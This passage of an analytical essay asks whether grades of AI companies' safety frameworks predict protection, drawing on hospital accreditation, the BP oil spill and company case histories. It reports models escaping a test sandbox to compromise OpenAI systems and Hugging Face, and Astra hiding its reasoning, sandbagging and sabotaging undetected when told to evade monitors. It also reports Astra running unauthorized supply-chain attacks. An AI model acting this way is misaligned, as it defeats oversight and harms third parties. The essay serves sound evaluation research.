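Unequal reporting will also complicate comparisons between AI frameworks and later results. A company that monitors its models closely will discover more failures than one that doesn't. Anthropic, for instance, could disclose an eleven-month gap in one of its protections only because it eventually found the gap. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would penalize the careful ones, much as the early COVID-19 studies penalized countries that counted deaths more thoroughly.

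Companies also differ in how severely their frameworks are tested. Those with the most capable models will usually reach dangerous thresholds first and attract more determined attackers. Some of them also have the highest-scoring frameworks. After a year or two, they might have the worst records because the others had not yet faced a serious test, just as eastern European countries had not by mid-2020. A fair comparison would have to allow for the number and difficulty of the tests each company had faced.

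Even if companies with better frameworks later do better, the frameworks may not be the reason. Anthropic and OpenAI have much more money and larger staffs than Cohere, which scored far below them in SaferAI's study. A grade could then roughly indicate a company's resources and competence, as the index does for countries, but still be of little help in choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI. It would also be a mistake to expect Cohere to become safer by copying Anthropic's text.

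The pandemic was an unusually good natural experiment because the same virus reached almost every country and researchers could at least estimate how many people died. AI companies are likely to face different threats at different times, and some failures may never become public.

### Hospital accreditation

The Global Health Security Index relied on public documents, so its mixed record provides little evidence about how well inspections predict performance. Hospital accreditation provides better evidence because inspectors visit the hospital, interview staff, examine records and watch employees care for patients. In the United States, a hospital can qualify for payment from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, through a private accreditor such as the Joint Commission or through an inspection by a state agency.

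*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2018) compared these two groups using Medicare patients treated for common medical conditions or undergoing common operations. Patients with medical conditions were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within 30 days if they were treated at an accredited one. Their death rate was also slightly lower, but the difference did not meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance. Surgical patients had no clear difference in deaths or readmissions.

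This study shows that private accreditation had little advantage over a state inspection. Inspectors had visited both groups of hospitals, so the study can't show whether inspection itself works, although people sometimes take it as evidence that it doesn't. Testing that would require a comparison with hospitals that nobody inspected, which are hard to find in a country where inspection is a condition of payment.

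A later systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), is more favorable. Of 24 studies that measured patients' outcomes, 15 reported a benefit and five found no effect. None concluded that accreditation made outcomes worse overall. However, the comparative studies that found lower death rates covered only two programs, the Joint Commission's and Denmark's. The tally also ignores the size and quality of the studies. Hospitals that do well in inspections may also have better staff or more money to begin with.

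The Danish work is the most relevant to AI because it compared hospitals by how well they met the accreditor's standards, rather than by whether they had a certificate. As *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* describes it, patients in hospitals with high compliance were less likely to die within 30 days, after adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, but no less likely to need urgent readmission. The article reports similar results for heart attack patients in a South Korean comparison of accredited and other hospitals.

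These findings are nearly the opposite of those for the United States, where the clearer difference was in readmissions. If accreditation improved care generally, one might expect it to affect the same outcomes everywhere. Health systems differ, so the inconsistency doesn't rule out a real benefit, but it makes any single favorable result less convincing.

The choice of accreditor seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, published in February 2026, compared American hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by DNV, a rival organization. Of 24 outcomes, only deaths from heart failure differed significantly. If the two groups were truly identical and the outcomes independent, the chance of at least one such difference at the usual 5% level would be

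1 − 0.95^24 = 0.71.

A single difference is therefore about what one would expect from chance.

This evidence gives some reason to prefer detailed inspection reports to certificates for AI companies. Almost every serious hospital passes, so a pass does little to distinguish good hospitals from mediocre ones. The degree of compliance, however, did predict deaths in Denmark. METR's criticism of the evidence in Anthropic's risk report was informative for the same reason.

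Hospital inspectors can check for practices that medical research has already linked to patients' health, such as measures to prevent infections, while AI evaluators have no settled standard for what is safe enough. Hospitals also treat enough patients for researchers to detect a difference of less than one percentage point in the death rate, which they could not do for rare catastrophes. So early inspections of AI companies may not achieve even the modest results found for hospitals.

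### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on April 20, 2010, as its crew finished an exploratory well. Eleven crew members died, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up to investigate. Oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. In 2009, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that then regulated offshore drilling, had approved BP's plan for responding to spills in the region.

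Someone without expertise could have found some of the plan's errors. The commission's final report noted that BP had listed walruses among the animals a spill might harm, although none live in the Gulf. BP had copied material on wildlife from government websites without checking whether it applied to the Gulf. The plan also named a wildlife expert who had died several years earlier, and a web link meant for a spill response contractor led to a Japanese entertainment site. Congressional investigators found that four other large oil companies had nearly identical plans, some of which also mentioned walruses.

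None of these mistakes made the spill worse. If a grader had pointed them out, BP could have corrected them quickly and received a better grade without shortening the spill. They were a useful warning because they suggested that neither BP nor its regulator had read the plan as something they might have to use, but a plan without such mistakes would not have shown that they had.

A more demanding reader with engineering knowledge could have found a serious gap in BP's plan by asking how the company would stop oil flowing from a well a mile below the surface. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes the commission's staff as finding that, apart from drilling a relief well, which takes months, BP had "no available, tested technique to stop a deepwater blowout". Titus checked OpenAI's early framework in a similar way.

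The plan's figures for collecting oil were harder to judge from the text. BP claimed its equipment could recover several times as much oil each day as the well turned out to release, but ships skimmed only a small fraction of the oil from the surface. Crews had rarely recovered much oil at sea in earlier spills, so a reader who knew that history would have been suspicious. But only a trial at sea could have shown how much BP's own contractors could collect in real waves, with oil spreading over a wide area. Clarke had called such plans "fantasy documents" a decade earlier.

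Other weaknesses would have appeared only in a realistic exercise. When BP lowered a large steel dome over the leak, icy crystals of gas and water clogged it, and the attempt failed. Legal Planet reports that the commission's staff found that MMS, the regulator, had at most four or five employees in Houston trying to oversee BP's efforts, one of whom compared the experience to standing in a hurricane. No one could have learned this from BP's plan, because the problem lay with the people who were supposed to check BP's work. The government also designated a "spill of national significance" for the first time, a step that puts a single national commander in charge. The U.S. Coast Guard described this as a test of existing laws, policies and procedures under extreme conditions.

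A drill would have helped only if its organizers had chosen the right scenario. An exercise simulating a leaking tanker, which holds a limited amount of oil at the surface, could have gone well without revealing that nobody knew how to close a deepwater well. AI companies could make the same mistake by rehearsing a familiar kind of misuse when the more serious danger is a model that resists control.

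In light of this case, graders of AI frameworks can ask of each safeguard whether anyone has made it work under conditions like those the framework describes. If a company says it will choose its safeguards once a model reaches a threshold, a grader can tell from the text that the answer is no. The company may still have time to develop them, because it can delay a model, whereas BP could not delay the oil. If the company does name a safeguard, the grader usually needs test results to answer the question.

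The two industries differ most in how easily they can get such results. An oil company would not cause a seabed blowout to test its preparedness, but an AI company can let testers attack its safeguards at modest cost and without releasing anything dangerous, as Anthropic did with METR.

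## What happened when AI companies' frameworks were put to use

Between May 2025 and December 2026, several AI companies had to act on their frameworks, usually because a model had reached a threshold or was close enough that the company could not rule out that it had. Most of what outsiders know about these events comes from the companies, so they know more about what the companies announced than about what happened internally.

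### Anthropic's first ASL-3 model

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had designed for models that could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All its earlier models had run under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic's policy at the time required ASL-3 for any model that had reached the relevant threshold or that the company had not yet found to be well below it.

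Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards and described its decision to apply them as a precaution. But by Anthropic's own summary of the rule, that uncertainty was arguably enough to require them. According to a critical post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, *TIME* had reported that safety evaluators found the model might help novices build biological weapons.

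Anthropic began preparing the safeguards when its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was still below the threshold, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company wanted to develop and test them before it was sure it needed them.

To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information. The classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that repeatedly get around a model's safeguards and so let someone extract a long chain of instructions. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. It also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and planned to train new classifiers on the ones they found.

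Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. For example, two people had to authorize access to the weights, and the company began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit makes copying them slow and gives the company time to notice a theft.

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard shortly before it had to meet it. Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on May 14, eight days before the release. It no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. When it announced the safeguards, Anthropic listed better protection against such insiders among its remaining work. Anyone who graded the policy in April would have given it credit for a requirement that was removed before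 the first test.

Anthropic followed the version of its framework then in force and accepted what it called a moderate increase in computing costs. It is harder to tell whether the safeguards worked. Nobody has linked a catastrophe to Opus 4, but that would probably be true even if the safeguards had been weak. The company also later disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its protections.

### OpenAI's "High" rating for biology

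OpenAI also revised its framework shortly before the first test. Under the 2023 version, it could release only models it scored as Medium risk or lower. It dropped that rule in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

The change was smaller than it sounds. The old rule scored the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new labels describe what a model can do before safeguards are added. A highly capable model with good safeguards might have passed under either version. But the old version capped the remaining risk at a set level, and the new one requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more to OpenAI's judgment. OpenAI also added a requirement, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for Safeguards Reports in which staff explain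 how they designed the safeguards and checked that they work.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at the High level for biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have strong security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. In June 2025, as its models approached this level, OpenAI published the steps it was taking, including more testing and work with outside experts. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, although the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

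OpenAI and Anthropic both applied the stronger safeguards when their evidence was inconclusive, whereas Collman and colleagues had complained that companies treat a model as safe when tests fail to show a danger. The two companies gave up fairly little by doing this, because they could still release the models.

### The "Critical" rating for Astra

The Critical level is more demanding than the High level. For cybersecurity, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes safeguards for the High level in an appendix but has no equivalent standard for Critical. A grader in 2025 could have seen that this standard was missing, but could not have known what OpenAI would include in it.

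OpenAI had to fill it in during the summer of 2026, just after a serious incident. In an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards broke out of the environment meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI soon found that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra either.

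| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses work on it that falls short of new security requirements |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back |
| September 1 | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
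| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical |
| December 1 | The UK AI Security Institute publishes its test of both models |

OpenAI's framework calls for a halt, but when OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, it stopped only the activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) nevertheless reported that the framework required the slowdown.

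OpenAI could argue in its defense that on August 7 it had not concluded that Astra was Critical, only that it might be. It could also argue that the new requirements were the missing standard, so work that met them could continue. However, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had defined the requirements and begun to apply them over several weeks. It is hard to tell from outside when the standard was complete, and therefore whether any earlier development broke the rule. Someone with access to the dated decisions could probably settle this in a day.

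The framework also had less to do with the two-week pause than it might seem. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It later said it had done so after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its training systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer while it set higher safety and security standards for them. The possible Critical rating led to other measures, such as monitoring every use of Astra with tools. The incident and the possible rating came so close together that nobody can cleanly separate their effects, but a company with no framework might also have stopped training after its models had broken into another firm.

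The incident also showed that OpenAI's safeguards covered part of its work poorly. The company admitted that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal use and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. Retrospective tests suggested that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the breach. For High cyber capabilities, the framework required protection against a misbehaving model in "large-scale internal deployment", but a test of hacking ability probably does not count as that. The Future of Life Institute had come close to identifying this weakness in its July index, based on evidence collected by June 3, which recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before broad use began, rather than after.

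After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reported evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Whether Astra's safeguards were enough

OpenAI's leadership decided whether the new safeguards were good enough, and published some of its evidence. In OpenAI's testing, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests that used jailbreaks to seek help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

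A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement but leaves room for a patient attacker. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.915^10 = 0.59.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including classifiers and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. The figure shows only why the company could not rely on refusals alone.

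OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI said that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to break safety rules.

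The 2025 framework already covered this problem. Under it, if a model with High or Critical capabilities turns out to be able to undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards should hold despite that ability. But the framework lists this under "potential response", so it is not clearly a condition for release. OpenAI's argument relies on Astra not being inclined to evade the monitors, because the company had shown that Astra sometimes could.

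On September 28, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In such an attack, the intruder tampers with software that the target depends on. OpenAI and AISI tested different situations, so both results can be correct. Together they suggest that a model can stay within security limits in one setting and break them in another, which makes it risky to treat a perfect score on the company's own test as proof of good behavior in general.

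AISI's December report concerns the Critical rating itself. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
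| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. This is the clearest independent confirmation so far that a company was right that its models had reached a threshold, although it came almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't show that the safeguards work or describe the public versions. The test network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

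The speed of the change shows that writing thresholds years ahead is risky. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that a model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said of the harder simulation, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### Grok 4, and two cases at Google

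xAI's conduct was worse than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Its draft framework, published in February 2025, committed it to sharing evaluation results. In July it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results, as Stelling and colleagues noted. xAI published a card for Grok 4 about six weeks later.

The draft had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them on cyber evaluations. xAI then removed the thresholds from the final framework, published in August, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had revised their texts before the test. In xAI's defense, the thresholds had appeared only in a draft, and a company may find while revising it that a benchmark is a poor sign of danger. But xAI gave no clear justification in the framework, and readers could no longer use the document to say that Grok 4 had reached a dangerous level.

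Google had a similar delay. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. Later that year, its technical report on Gemini 2.5 disclosed that the model had reached an early warning level for cyberattacks, but not the threshold itself. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. This is how an early warning should work, but it was an easy test because the company did not have to delay or withdraw anything.

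### How companies rewrote their pause commitments

In all these cases the company could eventually release its model. Commitments to stop are harder to keep, and companies have tended to change them before having to act on them.

Anthropic made the most prominent change. In the 2023 version of its policy, it promised to pause if safeguards were not ready in time. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

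The argument may well be right, but Anthropic could also have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. A promise to pause unilaterally gives little protection if the company would withdraw it to avoid falling behind, except perhaps by encouraging rivals to make similar promises.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger levels. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The institute recommended that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse their changes. Its recommendations for OpenAI focused on executives' power to override safety advisers, and those for Meta focused on measurable thresholds and audits.

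This is a judgment by critics. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But the changes in wording are public, so readers can check them whether or not they share those views.

In the 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it might lower its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that the safeguards were sufficient, not by using this exception.

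The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify. Such conditional promises can work if every company believes the others will stop, but if each doubts the others, all of them can keep their promises and continue development. None of the three has offered to stop first or defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

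In August 2026, the two leading companies then behaved differently. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety. That month, Anthropic said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of their usual roles. The comparison is weak evidence of which company was more careful, because OpenAI had just had a serious breach and the two companies were assessing different models. But someone who had read only their frameworks would probably have expected Anthropic, rather than OpenAI, to slow down.

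OpenAI has also announced it will revise its framework again. It wants the new version to connect its safeguards across training and deployment, and to better account for what future models can do and where they operate. The new version may be stronger, since OpenAI says it now requires more evidence of good behavior throughout training.

### Earlier scores and later conduct

The table sets SaferAI's scores for the frameworks beside what the companies did.

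| Company | SaferAI score | Conduct when a commitment came into play | Pause pledge weakened, according to the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Applied ASL-3 before it was sure it had to, after narrowing the security standard | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Applied High safeguards for biology as a precaution; restricted work on Astra, then released it with new safeguards | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | – | Yes |
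| Google DeepMind | 20% | Increased testing after an early warning; published a model card late | Yes |
| xAI | 16% | Released Grok 4 without a model card, then removed thresholds the model had passed | Not named |

The third column gives some support to the scores. The two highest-scoring companies applied costly safeguards while their evidence was still uncertain, and the lowest-scoring company broke a simple promise to publish results. The last column suggests the opposite, because both top scorers weakened their pledges and xAI did not.

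Neither pattern is strong evidence. If the scores had nothing to do with pause pledges, the one company not named would still be the lowest scorer one time in five. A company also has to make a pledge before it can weaken one. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting its thresholds to release decisions, so xAI had little to withdraw, which should not count in its favor.

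Also, only events after the study's publication, such as OpenAI's handling of Astra, can test whether the scores predict anything. Grok 4 came out before the version of xAI's framework that SaferAI scored, and the researchers discuss the missing model card in their study. Anthropic and OpenAI also took their first precautionary steps before the study was published. The companies' tests are not comparable either, since OpenAI had to deal with a model at its highest level of danger and xAI only had to publish a document.

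The pledges do say something about how long commitments last. An earlier invented example gave a commitment a 0.7 chance of still being in force when a dangerous capability arrives. If that figure applied to each of the four pause pledges, and the companies decided independently, the chance of all four weakening would be

0.3^4 = 0.008,

or less than 1%. The companies watch one another closely, so their decisions were not independent, and a weakened pledge may still have some force. Even so, 0.7 now looks optimistic for promises to stop. It may be about right, or even too low, for promises to apply safeguards that let the company carry on. Anthropic, for instance, rewrote its policy in 2026 but still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

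The record so far suggests that a firm promise to halt development is less likely to survive than a firm promise to run classifiers. A grader reading a new framework could therefore give less weight to a promise to halt, particularly when the company expects to reach the threshold soon and has strong competitors.

It is also hard to know how much of the companies' good conduct is due to their frameworks, because governments have started to intervene. The Future of Life Institute recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. A company that expects such an order has reason to be careful even without a framework.

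*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) assessed more systematically whether companies kept their promises, although it did not examine safety frameworks. It turned the eight commitments that leading AI companies made to the US government from July 2023 onwards into detailed criteria, then scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behavior. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of them scored zero.

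These scores come closer to measuring adherence than any grade of a framework's text does, and they show that companies that signed the same promises can differ widely in how they act on them. But like other outside assessments, the study depends on what companies disclose, so a company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret would score zero, the same as a company that does nothing.

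## What it would take to show that grades predict protection

SaferAI's scores match some of what the companies later did and conflict with the rest, and five companies are too few to show which pattern is real. Adding the other seven wouldn't resolve this. Even if researchers could measure in a few years how much protection each of the twelve frameworks had delivered, the correlation with the grades would have to be above 0.58 or below −0.58 to be distinguishable from chance by the usual standard. If grades and protection were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation that strong about 5% of the time.

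### Sample size

A real relationship could easily be weaker than that. By a common convention in psychology, a correlation of 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation *r*, a study needs roughly

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh *r*)² + 3

cases. The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, while artanh (the inverse hyperbolic tangent) converts correlations to a scale on which their random errors are about equally large. For a true correlation of 0.3 the answer is 85 cases, and for 0.5 it is about 30.

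With twelve companies, a study would have about a 15% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 and a 38% chance of detecting one of 0.5. If it found no significant correlation, the grades could still be either worthless or fairly informative. Only correlations above 0.58 would be statistically significant, so if the true correlation were 0.3, any study that detected it would report a figure at least almost twice as large.

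### Errors in the grades and the outcomes

These figures assume that nobody makes mistakes in grading the frameworks or in judging the results. Random errors in either one weaken the correlation that researchers observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the grades × reliability of the outcomes).

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation is

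0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.32,

and the study needs about 73 cases instead of 30. Both reliabilities are assumptions, but outcomes would certainly contain errors. Two careful people could disagree, for example, about whether OpenAI's partial pause on Astra satisfied a rule that called for a halt. Researchers can divide the observed 0.32 by 0.65 to recover the 0.5, but this widens the margin of error in the same proportion, so it can't replace better measurement or more cases.

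Bunched scores make the problem worse. SaferAI's totals run only from 8% to 34%, and six of the twelve lie between 16% and 21%. Their standard deviation is 8.2 points, so a typical grading error of 5 points would leave the totals with a reliability of about 0.63. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the same error would leave a reliability of 0.94.

Much of the spread in scores also comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. The other ten scores have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, so an error of 5 points could account for nearly all the differences among them. A correlation across all twelve would therefore mostly compare Anthropic and OpenAI with everyone else. Since no framework scored above 34%, a study of these frameworks couldn't show how well one that scored 80% would protect people.

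### Years without a catastrophe

It might seem simpler to wait and see which companies avoid a disaster. But suppose that a company with a strong framework has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a company with a weak one has a 2% chance. Over three years, the first has a 98.5% chance of causing none and the second a 94.1% chance. Someone who initially thought a framework equally likely to be strong or weak should, after three quiet years, put the chance that it is strong at

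0.985 / (0.985 + 0.941) = 0.51.

Thirty years without a large failure would raise it only to 0.61. A useful study therefore has to count smaller, more frequent events, such as a withdrawn promise, a skipped test or a defeated safeguard. These may not predict large failures, though.

### Ratings of other companies

Researchers have run this kind of test on ratings of corporate governance, the arrangements by which shareholders and directors supervise a company's managers. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) compared the ratings that four commercial firms had given US companies by December 31, 2005, with what happened to those companies afterwards. Each firm's ratings covered between 1,565 and 6,714 companies. The outcomes included shareholder lawsuits and restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published.

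Two of the four ratings had some association with later restatements, and the association was stronger for the rating from GovernanceMetrics International (GMI). Of 1,489 companies with a GMI rating and enough financial data, 108 restated their accounts. A statistical model that used only the financial data flagged 98 companies, 11 of which restated. With the GMI rating added, it flagged 240, 28 of which restated. The model identified more of the restatements, but its overall accuracy fell from 88% to 80%, and predicting "no restatement" for every company would have been about 93% accurate. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor test of a rating when failures are rare. Researchers should report how many failures the rating caught and how many false alarms it raised.

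The best-known rating, from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), had almost no predictive value. ISS had weighted its 64 variables by how well they correlated with risk and past performance. Graders of AI frameworks could make the same mistake by adjusting their criteria until the scores matched the events of 2025 and 2026. That match would be little evidence that the scores could predict the next event.

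A study of environmental ratings was somewhat more encouraging. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) tested the ratings of KLD, an agency that listed each company's environmental "strengths" and "concerns" separately. Companies with more concerns later had slightly more pollution and more regulatory violations, but the strengths did not accurately predict either. If AI frameworks are similar, a total score that combines good and bad marks would hide the bad marks, which are more useful for prediction.

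### A feasible study

A study of AI frameworks could get more cases by following single commitments instead of whole companies. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) shows how many cases a smaller unit can provide. It uses 1,120 separate findings from 449 evaluation reports to examine whether AI companies act on problems that outsiders find.

The organizers would start by using a fixed rule to choose ten commitments from each of the twelve frameworks, for a total of 120 cases, including promises that are easy to keep and ones that are hard to keep. Each commitment has to be specific enough that someone could later tell whether the company kept it, like Naver's promise to test its models every three months. A statement that a company "may consider" a pause would not qualify, but the organizers should report how many such statements each framework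 contains, because leaving them out would make vague frameworks look better than they are.

Next, an editor would rewrite the commitments in neutral language, without company names or in-house terms such as "ASL-3". Graders on the Future of Life Institute's panel know which company they are grading, so what they have heard about its conduct could influence their view of its text. Some graders would still recognize a passage, so the organizers should ask them afterwards to guess the company and check whether the guesses are more accurate than chance. AI graders may be harder to blind than people, because their training data could include the original documents.

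Six people would then separately grade every commitment on how likely the company is to keep it in force, how likely the company is to follow it, and how likely the safeguard is to work. If a single grader's scores have an ICC of 0.4, the average of six has an ICC of 0.8. In the earlier example, raising the reliability of the grades from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts the number of cases needed from 73 to 54. At ten minutes per commitment, the grading would take 120 hours in total.

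The organizers would publish the grades, the outcome definitions and the analysis plan before the events the grades are meant to predict. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that medical researchers use to find weaknesses in studies of prediction. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used the tool, lists concerns including whether a predictor is available when it is meant to be used, how researchers define and time the outcome, and whether information about the outcome leaks into the prediction. Publishing early guards against such leaks, and fixing the definitions prevents the organizers from choosing whichever outcome makes the grades look best.

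| Question | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the commitment still in force? | After 18 months, the wording is as strong, weaker or gone | Successive versions of the framework |
| Did the company follow it? | Yes, no, unknown or not yet tested | Model cards, inspectors' reports, disclosures required by law |
| Does the safeguard hold? | What it costs outside testers to defeat it | Attacks on every company's models under the same conditions |

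Changes in wording are the easiest outcome to measure. Judges could read the old and new passages with names and dates removed and say which one binds the company more tightly. Results would come quickly because companies revise their frameworks often.

Adherence is much harder to judge from outside. The Belfer study counted 179 findings that met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company. Some companies may have fixed the problem without announcing it. A study of commitments therefore needs an "unknown" category, and it should count a promise as "not yet tested" if the conditions that would trigger it never arose.

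California's SB 53 may reduce the unknowns. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains that the law aims to generate evidence for later policy and that government bodies can verify companies' claims.

Outside testers already produce some of the evidence on safeguards. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make each of four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help for under $300. Anthropic and OpenAI also have SaferAI's highest scores, but two of the four companies picked at random would be that same pair one time in six.

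Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader index in December. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether a model's refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The index also rewards models for answering harmless requests. That is useful to customers but isn't protection, so the study should use only the results for refusals under attack. Neither benchmark tests security against theft or control over a model that resists oversight.

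Whoever judges the outcomes should not know the grades and should be independent of the companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, offers a reasonable standard of independence. Under that standard, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.

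The sample would shrink from one question to the next. With the invented figures used earlier, 70% of the 120 commitments (84) would still be in force when needed, and companies would follow 80% of those (67). Only these 67 could be used to test whether a safeguard works when a company carries out its promise.

Finally, the analysis should compare the grades with simpler predictors, such as a company's revenue or whether a commitment could delay a release. If one of these is as accurate as six experts' grades in predicting whether a company keeps a commitment, the grades add little.

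### Commitments from the same company

The 120 commitments provide less evidence than 120 independent cases would, because the same chief executive, budget and competitors affect everything a company promises. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, for example, a single decision changed several commitments at once.

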